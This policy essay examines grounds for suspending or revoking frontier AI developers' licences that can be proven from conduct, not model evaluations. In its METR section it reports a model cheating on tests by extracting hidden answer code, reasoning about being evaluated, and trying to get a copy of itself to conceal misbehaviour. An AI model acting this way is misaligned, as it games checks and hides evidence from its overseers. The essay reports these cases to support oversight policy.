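# Grounds for suspending or revoking a frontier AI developer's licence without model evaluations

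## What a frontier AI licence would be, and what governments can do today

A frontier AI licence would be permission from a public authority that a company would need to lawfully develop or release the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nuclear power stations already need similar permission to operate. Licensing for frontier AI is still mostly a proposal.

An authority that grants a licence can normally withdraw it if it has a reason. The reason may concern the model, such as a finding that it can help an amateur build a biological weapon. Such a finding requires a model evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. The reason may also concern the company. If managers forged a safety record, an inspector can prove it from the company's files without testing any model.

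Food trucks show how registration, licensing, suspension, revocation and non-renewal differ. A city that only registers food trucks keeps a list of names and addresses and turns nobody away. A city that licenses them can refuse applicants and set conditions, such as keeping meat below a set temperature, logging the readings daily and letting inspectors in. If an inspector finds the fridge broken, the city may suspend the licence, which closes the truck until the owner repairs the fridge. If the city finds that the owner invented a year of temperature readings, it may revoke the licence, which ends it permanently, and the owner must apply for a new one to trade again. The city may also decline to renew a twelve-month licence, which leaves the owner without permission to trade once it expires.

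Nobody in this example has tested the food. The invented readings are a conduct ground, meaning a reason for suspension or revocation that the authority can prove from the licensee's acts and records. Salmonella in the chicken would be like a capability ground, which in AI requires a finding about what a model can do or how dangerous it is.

The case for suspending or revoking a licence over a developer's conduct starts from the weakness of model evaluations. Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, an early outline of a licensing system, that the science of AI evaluation was in its infancy and that leading developers were still discovering safety problems and new abilities in their models after release. Smith still wanted rigorous evaluations to be a condition of any licence. But a regulator that relies on evaluations alone can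 act only as quickly and with as much certainty as the tests allow.

### What a licence can attach to

Smith divides the making of a frontier model into three stages: assembling a large cluster of specialised chips, training the model on it, and deploying the result. Each stage could require a licence. In his example, Microsoft, which supplied the computing hardware for ChatGPT, would need a licence for its data centres. OpenAI would need a development licence to train a frontier model in one of those approved centres, and another licence to release it to customers. Smith also allows for simpler designs. A government could issue a single licence before development begins and make the company meet requirements throughout to keep it. Or it could license only the release, and refuse that licence to a company that had trained the model insecurely.

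The designs differ most in what happens when the regulator withdraws a licence. If it withdraws Microsoft's data-centre licence, nobody may train a frontier model at that site, and OpenAI has to find another even if it did nothing wrong. If it withdraws OpenAI's training licence, OpenAI must stop training its next model but can keep selling its current ones. If it withdraws a release licence, customers lose the product, but the company keeps the model's weights (its trained numerical parameters) and its staff can still run the model in-house. Where a developer has published the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, the regulator can stop the developer from distributing them further but cannot retrieve the copies that others have downloaded.

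A licence that attaches to the company itself covers all of these activities, as well as conduct that is not tied to a particular model, such as how the company vets new staff. But full revocation would cut off the customers of every product the company has, including products that had nothing to do with the misconduct. If the law allows partial suspension, a regulator can limit this disruption by suspending only some of the licensed activity.

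Smith thought that a licence for release alone would come too late, because a rival state could steal a powerful model trained on a cluster with serious security holes before the developer had asked permission to release it. His proposed conditions therefore start with security during training: approved facilities, controls on access to the model, programmes against insider threats and hardware protection for the weights. An inspector could check most of these without querying the model.

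### Regulating companies or models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes the fullest argument for regulating companies rather than models. It focuses on the trigger, the test that decides who falls under the law. Model-based laws usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. California's SB 1047 initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Legislators later added a minimum training cost of $100 million, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

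Ball and Ramakrishnan think this measure is a poor guide to danger and will become a worse one. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering and improves when it gets more computing time per question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the SB 1047 threshold. Lawyers counting the operations would also have to decide whether to include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, whether a run that crashes and restarts counts twice, and how to count compute once models keep learning after release. American states could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a motive to keep each model just under the threshold.

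Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the law could name the dangerous abilities directly, because if finding a dangerous property brings a company under regulation, the company gains by not looking. The same problem applies to revoking a licence on capability grounds. The public currently depends on these companies for much of what it knows about the models.

They propose instead a trigger based on spending, which an accountant could check. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. They expect such a trigger to need revising less often, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. By their count, the United States had five to ten frontier developers.

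More important for licensing, the law could then cover failures that no rule about the properties of models addresses. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that guards a valuable algorithmic secret so poorly that a foreign state steals it, one that fails to vet an employee who later sabotages its safety systems, and one that quietly abolishes an internal governance body. They compare banks with drug makers. A drug rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so the law approves drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight through a failure in the bank's own processes, so much financial law applies to the institution. A widely used AI system seems to them more like a bank's product, because it needs constant monitoring against attack.

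Ball and Ramakrishnan answer two objections to a $1 billion spending threshold. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below it. They reply that courts and regulators already have tools for dealing with this, such as the common-control tests in banking law, and that with so few firms at the frontier, the split would be easy to spot. The second objection, which they find harder, is that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a law covering only the biggest spenders will miss them. They concede that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, and claim only that the frontier firms would still need their own rules.

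The paper lists possible duties, ranging from disclosure to nuclear-style oversight with site-specific operating licences and continuous inspection, but it does not choose among them and so does not endorse licensing. Its argument does show that a regulator could hold a company to duties unconnected with any model's test results. It does not address whether a company that breaches those duties should lose its permission to operate.

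### Proposals since 2023

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that included a licensing regime for advanced models. Smith cites it as the political background to his own outline of January 2024. Later that year, California's SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety plans and take reasonable care, and let the state's attorney general seek damages, but it would not have created a licence that the state could grant or withdraw.

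In 2025, Senator Hawley introduced a bill that would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system unless they complied with a new Department of Energy evaluation programme, including its requirement to hand over detailed information on training and model architecture. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Like a licence requirement, the bill would stop non-compliant developers from deploying. But the prohibition would apply automatically, so there would be no licence for an official to suspend.

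The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, Casar complained that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck." According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

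The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, temporarily pause work on "advanced" systems and then require something close to a licence for them. Artificial superintelligence here means roughly a system that outperforms people across most fields or could disempower humanity. The House bill generally defines advanced systems as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the SB 1047 figure, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the number every year. Until that department had its full staff and its safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system or deploy an unreleased one. Afterwards, companies would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

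Under Sanders and Casar's proposal, entities that violate or try to circumvent the pause or the ban would face "the corporate death penalty," according to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains the phrase as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and ends its business permanently. This goes well beyond revoking a licence, which leaves a company able to sell other things and apply again. The House bill also includes prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions, and ten-year bans from the AI industry, according to The Standard. The industry ban is closer than dissolution to the loss of a licence, because it removes a permission without ending the existence of whoever held it.

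Parts of this scheme would need no model evaluation. To show that a company trained a covered system during the pause, an investigator would need the company's computing records and a count of operations, which would raise the difficulties Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. To prove a breach of the superintelligence ban, however, someone would have to establish what the system can do. The approval stage would probably also depend on evaluations, since the sponsors want the department to run a model review process and to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their life cycles.

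### What Washington can do in late 2026

Frontier developers in the United States hold no general licence that the federal government could revoke. President Trump's main order on the subject, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), sets up a voluntary arrangement. Federal agencies design a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer can decline to take part. A conduct-based licence would be binding, and it would depend on how a developer behaves rather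 than on what its models can do.

Section 3(c) of the executive order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This is narrower than The Standard's description of the order as ruling out mandatory licensing before release. Section 3(c) stops an official from citing the voluntary framework as the legal basis for a licence, but it does not restrict what agencies can do under other laws, and section 5 preserves whatever authority they already have. Section 5 also denies private parties any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue under section 3(c). An executive order also cannot prevent Congress from enacting a licensing statute.

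Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws. On 12 June it directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever those people were. Anthropic responded by removing both models for all users. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which under the export regulations can confidentially notify a single company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Anthropic had lawfully offered the models without a licence until the letter required one. Because it had none that day, the letter had much the same practical effect as a suspension.

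Its legal footing is doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals of every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. The regulations do treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a user who types a question and receives an answer never sees the model's weights or source code, and Commerce has previously classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government might reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on its answers (distillation). The essay considers this argument weak because the regulations exempt compiled software from the release rule, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. The essay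 calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain." A company called Legion Legaltech filed suit on 23 June.

In June 2026, the federal government could halt a frontier model within a day under a statute that Congress wrote for exports. This power is a poor substitute for a conduct-based licence because it depends on who receives a technology and what it might help them do. It gives officials no obvious way to act against a developer that falsifies safety reports while serving only American customers. The Congressional Research Service described the suspended model as one "showing advanced cyber capabilities," which suggests that the reason for the suspension was the model's capabilities rather than the developer's conduct.

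Congress may add to these powers. In September the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections then gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original backer of the House bill, wants a pause and a superintelligence ban on the agenda from the first day. But neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

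Narrower bills look more likely to pass. Representative Lori Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act, a House bill she had written with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had not signed on to her changes. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. A regulator cannot punish a company for concealing an incident until a law requires the company to report it, so these provisions matter even though they are not licence provisions. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, went further and asked for both incident reporting and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, an authority that would rest on a capability ground.

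Lau and colleagues expect that US states may move faster. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and in November Democrats took full control of six more states. However, Forkast reports that all G20 members endorsed principles in early September that advise against new AI-specific regulators and favour existing sector frameworks. A government could follow that advice and still license developers through an existing ministry. Smith considered the Commerce and Energy Departments for this role, as well as a new agency.

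### Objections to licensing

Smith, who favours licensing, also warns that sprawling requirements could entrench a few powerful companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly answer this concern by noting that a high enough spending threshold exempts startups. That helps a company that spends $50 million a year, but does less for a challenger approaching $1 billion, which would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to threaten the leaders. Revoking a licence in a market of five to ten firms also hands customers to the remaining firms, so a regulator worried about concentration may hesitate to do it.

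Opponents also fear that licensing would slow American development while China carries on. Trump opens his order by refusing to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation." Sanders answers that the two countries should negotiate limits, as Reagan and Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons, but he cannot promise that China would agree. The objection is strongest against rules that make every company wait for approval before each release. Suspending a developer for lying to an inspector delays only that developer. Its competitors have to keep honest records, which is a real burden but a much smaller one than waiting for approval.

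An official who can revoke licences could use that power against a company whose politics he disliked. This is the hardest of these objections to dismiss because the events of June 2026 made political misuse a more credible concern. Commerce acted by secret letter and without warning, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that developers and their customers were worried about the government's readiness to intervene. But the same events also weaken the objection, because Commerce acted without any AI licensing law. Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself said government should be able to block unsafe deployments as part of a statutory process.

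A statute that lists the grounds for withdrawal and requires evidence for them would give a court more to review than Commerce's letter did. The protection this offers depends on the drafting, because a power to revoke "in the public interest" would leave an official nearly as free as before. Tight drafting would conflict with Smith's priorities. He thought speed might be the most important attribute of an AI regulator and wanted one with the power to react boldly and flexibly to surprises. A company out of favour with the government would have reason to fear that freedom.

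## Writing a ground that does not depend on testing the model

The wording of a ground for revoking a licence determines what evidence the regulator will need. If the company appeals, a tribunal (a court or panel that can overturn the decision) must decide whether the ground applies. The drafter can check the wording by asking whether a tribunal could decide this from documents, computer logs and witnesses, without anyone running the model.

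A tribunal that reads test results without running any tests may still be making a finding about capability. Suppose an outside laboratory reports that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen. If the tribunal has to decide whether the laboratory is right, the case depends on what the model can do. If the charge is instead that managers received this report and then told the regulator that no test had found a problem, the tribunal needs only the report, the managers' emails and their letter to the regulator. The charge could succeed even if the laboratory was wrong about the pathogen. Hiding a bad test result is therefore a conduct ground, even though the main exhibit is a model evaluation.

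Mixed grounds appear to concern the developer's conduct alone but also require some proof of what the model can do, usually because the duty applies only to models above a certain level of danger.

### Sorting sample clauses

Bills and drafts from 2026 contain examples of each kind. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to file disclosure statements and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. Anthropic has pitched lawmakers a draft that would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or of damage above $1 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.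 The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence partly by a system's ability to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's guide, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Recast as grounds for revoking a developer's licence, these provisions and some simpler ones sort as follows.

| Sample ground | What the tribunal must decide | Kind |
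|---|---|---|
| The licensee gave the regulator a safety record that it knew was false | What happened, what the record contained and who knew | Conduct |
| The licensee trained a frontier model without a current disclosure statement | Whether the statement was on file and how much computing the training used | Conduct |
| The licensee failed to report a theft of model weights within 72 hours | When staff learned of the theft and when they reported it | Conduct |
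| The licensee did not keep a working means of shutting down its systems | Whether the procedure existed and worked in drills | Conduct, unless the model itself resists |
| The licensee failed to report that a model had deceived it in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe | What the model did, and whether this made a catastrophe more likely | Mixed |
| The licensee left out safeguards that it owed for any model able to help make a biological weapon | Which safeguards existed, and whether the model had that ability | Mixed |
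| The licensee's model poses an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | What the model can do and how likely the harm is | Capability |
| The licensee released a system that can keep running when a person tries to shut it down | How the system behaves when someone tries | Capability |

A drafter can miss that a ground about a company's conduct also depends on what its model can do. A company accused of leaving out biological safeguards will answer that its model was never capable enough to need them, and the hearing will become an argument about evaluations.

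One way around this is to tie the duty to the company's own classification. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High capability" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. If the law required certain safeguards for any model its developer classified as High, a regulator could use the card to prove that the duty applied. But this would reward companies for not assessing their models, the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan identified with capability triggers. The law would also have to require developers to classify their models and record the result by a fixed date. Even then, a company could rate a model too low in good faith, and nobody could show the mistake without testing the model.

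### The parts of a ground

Consider a clause that lets the regulator revoke a licence if the licensee "has failed to take safety seriously." Two honest officials could read the same file and disagree about it, and a company could not tell in advance what would cost it the licence. A usable version might read:

> The regulator may suspend or revoke a licence if the licensee released a frontier model to customers without the written approval that its published safety framework required, and a responsible person knew that the approval was missing or ignored an obvious risk that it was. This ground applies only if the missing approval could have influenced a decision by the regulator. "Responsible person" means a director, the head of safety or security, or anyone with authority to release a model. The licensee must keep approval records and release logs for five years. The tribunal may treat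 a missing record as evidence that nobody gave the approval.

The duty comes from the safety framework, a developer's written rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow one. Because each developer writes its own framework, a developer could avoid this ground by promising very little, so the bill would also require a Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements. If a framework required approval only for dangerous models, the ground would become a mixed one again.

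The act that triggers this ground is a release without approval, which happens on a particular day and leaves a log entry. The drafter has to define such events broadly enough to cover the cases that matter. Broadband Breakfast notes that under the AI Kill Switch Act, an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and the Act covers only systems that a company offers to others. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, began inside an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model. A reporting duty with those limits might not have covered the breach that prompted the bill.

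The next part is the state of mind, which in the sample clause is knowledge or recklessness, meaning ignoring an obvious risk. An honest slip is excused. A stricter clause could also cover negligence, or drop the mental element so that the missing approval is enough by itself. The FRONTIER Act requires knowledge for false statements in a developer's public report on a model, and exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Its rule on incidents is stricter, because the 72 hours start when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay by claiming that it was not yet certain.

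That rule does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If an engineer finds evidence of a theft on Friday morning and the head of compliance hears of it on Tuesday, the deadline could fall on Monday or on Friday. Counting only what executives know would encourage staff to keep bad news from them, while counting what anyone knows would make the company answerable for a suspicion that a junior employee never mentioned. A sensible compromise would count anyone whose job includes safety, security or reporting, and require everybody else to pass concerns to them. The drafter should also deal with automated monitoring, since software may flag an incident a week before anyone reads the alert. The clause could treat the company as knowing of an alert after, say, 24 hours.

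Requiring a breach to be material excludes trivial ones. A fact or failure is material if it could influence the regulator's decision. For example, it would be material that the safety team withheld approval because tests were unfinished, but not that it gave approval on an outdated form.

The last two sentences of the sample clause deal with evidence. Without a duty to keep records, a company could defeat the ground by deleting its logs. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires a large developer to keep its annual compliance audits for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

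The rewritten clause is more precise but covers only one kind of failure, unlike the vague one, which covered everything. A full statute would need a list of such clauses, and a company might still misbehave in a way that nobody thought to include.

### What the Atomic Energy Act allows

American nuclear law has had a list like this since 1954. Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act (in Title 42 of the US Code) gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission four grounds for revoking a licence. The nuclear equivalent of capability evidence would be technical evidence about how dangerous a plant is.

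The first ground is a material false statement in the application or in any other statement of fact that the Commission may require from applicants and licensees. The Commission must show that the statement was false and material, but it does not have to show that the reactor was unsafe. The section does not mention intent.

The second ground covers conditions that would have justified refusing the licence in the first place, whether they are revealed by a report, record, inspection or "other means." The condition might concern the company, such as too little money to run the plant safely, or the plant itself, such as a crack in a reactor vessel. In an AI statute, the same words would let a regulator revoke a licence because a new evaluation had found a dangerous ability. A drafter who wanted to list only grounds based on conduct would have to limit this one to the company's condition, such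 as its finances or security staffing.

The third ground is failure to build or run a facility according to the licence and its technical specifications. The need for capability evidence depends on the specification. Server records would be enough to check whether a developer kept model weights on approved servers, but checking whether a model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons would mean running the model.

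The fourth ground is any breach of the Act or of a Commission regulation. It would be a conduct ground if the developer broke a rule about record-keeping, and a capability ground if it broke a rule against releasing dangerous models.

Only the first ground requires materiality. As section 186 is worded, even a small breach of a regulation would allow the Commission to revoke a licence. The word "may" protects licensees from an extreme result by letting the Commission choose a lesser response. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Modification and revocation of licenses* (2010) also allows the Commission to suspend or modify certain nuclear licences, in whole or in part, for the same kinds of reason. FindLaw reproduces similar wording in a related rule, current as of January 2025.

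### What the FRONTIER Act would require for auditors

The FRONTIER Act would license AI developers' auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations, rather than the developers themselves. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one to judge whether its safety framework and other precautions were adequate.

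The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that developers themselves would only have to register. To operate a frontier model, a large developer would have to pay a fee and file a disclosure statement containing little more than its names, addresses, owners and contacts. It could be fined for failing to register, but the registration provision gives officials no power to cancel a registration for misconduct.

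Section 3(c)(2)(C) of the bill would require the Commerce Department to write regulations that include six findings, any one of which would oblige the government to revoke an auditor's licence.

| Finding about the auditor | Needs capability evidence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| (i) Its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | Sometimes | Personnel files can disprove a claim about staff qualifications, but a claim about what a benchmark detects may need technical evidence |
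| (ii) It departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work | No | The tribunal can compare the plan with the auditor's working files |
| (iii) A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry | No | Ownership and payment records would show this |
| (iv) Models that it verified do not achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk | Yes | Someone must assess the models and their safeguards |
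| (v) New technology has made its methods obsolete | Yes | Someone must show what the methods miss in newer models |
| (vi) It has failed to meet its obligations under section 5 of the bill | Mostly no | Most of these concern access, deadlines, records and honest reporting |

Finding (iv) would be the hardest to prove. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a tribunal would have to estimate the benefits as well. An auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's refusal to act caused the failure. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, welcomes the power to revoke a licence when an auditor's work "does not hold up in the field." That test of results would catch an incompetent auditor who followed every procedure, but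 it would also require the kind of measurement that conduct grounds avoid.

Finding (vi) has a different weakness, which is that it contains no materiality requirement and, unlike section 186, leaves the official no choice. Read literally, it would force the government to revoke a licence over one report filed a day late. The regulations might soften this, because the bill also calls for rules on when a failing should lead to corrective action and when it should lead to loss of the licence.

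If an auditor concludes that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, section 5 would give it 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce. An auditor that wrote down that conclusion but did not alert the Secretary would be in breach whether or not the conclusion was correct, so the breach could be proved without testing the model.

A law licensing developers could use findings (i) and (ii) almost unchanged, replacing the auditor's plan with the developer's safety framework. The bill's wording may change before any vote. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the July text as pending in committee, and Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Representative Trahan published a summary of a revised version but not its text.

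### The argument for conduct grounds

The case for putting conduct grounds in a licensing law has four premises:

1. A regulator that takes away a company's licence should be able to prove its reasons.
2. Measurements of what a frontier model can do are often too contested to serve as proof.
3. What a company did usually leaves records and witnesses that can prove it.
4. A regulator that relies on a company's reports cannot supervise a company that misleads it.

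If these points hold, the law should include some grounds that a regulator can prove from the developer's conduct alone. This does not imply that the law should drop grounds based on the model's capabilities.

The first premise follows from the severity of revocation. It is weaker for a short emergency suspension, when waiting for proof could be dangerous.

The best recent evidence for the second comes from METR, a research non-profit that tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). It estimates the length of task that the model can complete half the time, which it calls the model's "50% time horizon."

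GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

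If a law allowed revocation for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, the company would cite 11.3 hours and the regulator 71 or 270, all from the same evaluation. The tribunal would have to decide how to treat cheating before it could decide whether the model exceeded the limit.

Evaluation awareness also makes tests less reliable, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore warned that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they might only have learned to avoid detection. It thought a traditional pre-release test could not settle the question, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

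Capabilities may still be provable despite these findings. Even with the spread of values, METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. A tribunal could weigh such expert judgement, as courts do in other technical cases. The time horizon measures skill at software tasks, and a test of biological knowledge might produce less disagreement.

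The third premise is true of many breaches but not all. A regulator can use a release log to establish when a model was released, and an email to establish who objected. Intent is harder to prove, especially if managers discussed the matter aloud rather than in writing. Some false claims about a model are also hard to disprove without testing it. If a company claims that its system cannot write working malware, the regulator must either test the claim or find internal documents showing that the company did not believe it.

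METR's evaluation also supports the fourth premise. OpenAI supplied the versions of the model that METR tested, answers to a questionnaire and reports of internal incidents. METR's reassuring conclusion depended partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. METR did not accuse the company of misleading it, and saw its openness about incidents as a good sign. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight. A dishonest developer could supply a weaker version of its model or leave out the worst incidents, and the evaluators might never know. Capability grounds therefore also depend on the developer's honesty, which is a strong reason to make deception a ground by itself.

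### Objections to conduct grounds

One objection to such grounds is that a company with poor records and a harmless model could lose its licence while a rival with good records built something much more dangerous. A materiality requirement partly addresses this by excluding trivial errors. Outsiders also rely on some of these records to learn about danger. For example, METR knew of the attempts to conceal misbehaviour because OpenAI had recorded and shared them.

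The reply is incomplete, because frontier AI has no licensing history to show whether companies with poor records build more dangerous models. A materiality requirement can also bring back the disputed measurements, because a tribunal may have to ask how worrying a missing test result was to decide whether it could have influenced the regulator. The law could reduce this problem by listing documents that always count as material, such as incident reports and release approvals, although a fixed list would sometimes treat a harmless omission as material.

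Conduct grounds also fail to cover an honest company whose model is dangerous. OpenAI openly classified GPT-5.6 as High capability in two areas and described its safeguards as sufficient to minimise the risks. If those safeguards proved inadequate despite the company's best efforts, a regulator with only conduct grounds might have no basis for suspending or revoking its licence. METR believes that, for current models, limited capability does more than alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits its developer's intentions) to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. If so, a law that ignored capability would ignore the main protection against that outcome.

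The usual answer is to also keep a ground based on the model's capabilities, as the FRONTIER Act does with its emergency orders against models that present an imminent catastrophic risk. A licence could also require the company to stop using a model once its own test results crossed a stated limit, so that continuing to use it would be misconduct. Both answers leave the regulator dependent on evaluations in the case where an error would do the most harm. A stopping rule helps only if the limit is set at the right level and the tests can detect when a model crosses it.

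*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles, such as a duty to keep frontier systems safe and secure. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, where companies satisfy the wording and forget the purpose. Because the risks are poorly understood and safety practices are immature, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles under close supervision and moving towards rules over time. That advice is hard to apply to revocation grounds, which need to be specific from the start.

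A regulator can supervise developers under broad principles and penalise them for disobeying specific orders. Suppose a licence requires "adequate" protection against insiders, and an inspector finds that 400 employees can copy a model's weights. The regulator would order the company to cut the number to 40 within 60 days. Disobeying that order, rather than inadequate protection, would be the ground for suspending or revoking the licence. The company would know exactly what it had to do, and a tribunal could check compliance by counting the accounts with access. Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements could already be rules and that the right level of detail varies between requirements.

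This arrangement needs inspectors who can recognise poor protection and write an order that improves it, yet Schuett and colleagues assume regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Without such inspectors, the company may cut the number of accounts to 40 but leave a shared password in place. An understaffed regulator may also spend its time on late forms because those cases are easiest to win.

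## Security breaches

A regulator could suspend or revoke a developer's licence if thieves copy a model's weights, an employee leaks them, or hackers break into the developer's systems without taking them. It could also do so if the developer's own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, break into someone else's systems.

The FRONTIER Act before the US House of Representatives defines "critical safety incidents" to include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, copying or alteration of the weights, and "loss of control" of the model. But the bill's definitions do not explain what loss of control means. If an agent broke into another company's servers and stopped as soon as engineers ended the test, the developer could argue that it had never lost control. A licensing law would be easier to apply if the ground for suspension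 or revocation were that the licensee's system had entered someone else's computers without permission. A tribunal could decide that from the two companies' logs, without knowing how capable the agent was.

### Breach and fault

A breach alone does not show that a developer deserves to lose its licence. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency steals model weights from two companies. One had let only 30 people access the weights and had fixed every weakness its testers found. The other had received a report eight months earlier describing the vulnerability the agency used, and had done nothing. Whether the law treats these companies differently depends on its standard of fault.

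| Standard | What the regulator must prove | Typical evidence | Outcome for the careful company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The breach happened | Network logs, or copies of the weights found elsewhere | The ground is met |
| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable developer would have | Earlier warnings, refused budgets, rivals' practice, expert witnesses | The ground is not met |
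| Named security standard | A required measure was missing | System settings, access lists, inspection reports | The ground is not met if every measure was in place |

Strict liability is the easiest standard to prove and gives developers a strong reason to invest in security. But revoking a careful company's licence would punish a crime victim that had no obvious mistake to correct. It would also give every developer a reason to hide thefts.

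A negligence standard would spare companies that took reasonable care, but an industry with five to ten frontier firms has little settled practice to judge them against. Negligence can also become a mixed ground, one that rests partly on model evaluations, because reasonable care depends partly on how dangerous the model is. The regulator can mostly avoid that question by relying on warnings the company received. If the company's own testers reported a vulnerability and rated it urgent, and nobody fixed it, a tribunal can find fault without evaluating the model.

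A named standard requires less judgement at the hearing because experts made the difficult choices when they wrote the standard. An inspector can also enforce it before a breach occurs. But it can go out of date, like any specific rule.

### Possible standards for model weights

One possible standard is the scale of five security levels for model weights that RAND published in 2024. Each level describes the attackers that a developer should be able to stop. A developer at level 1 should be able to stop amateurs, and a developer at level 2 should also be able to stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds organised cybercrime groups and insiders. Level 4 adds the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 adds those agencies' highest-priority operations.

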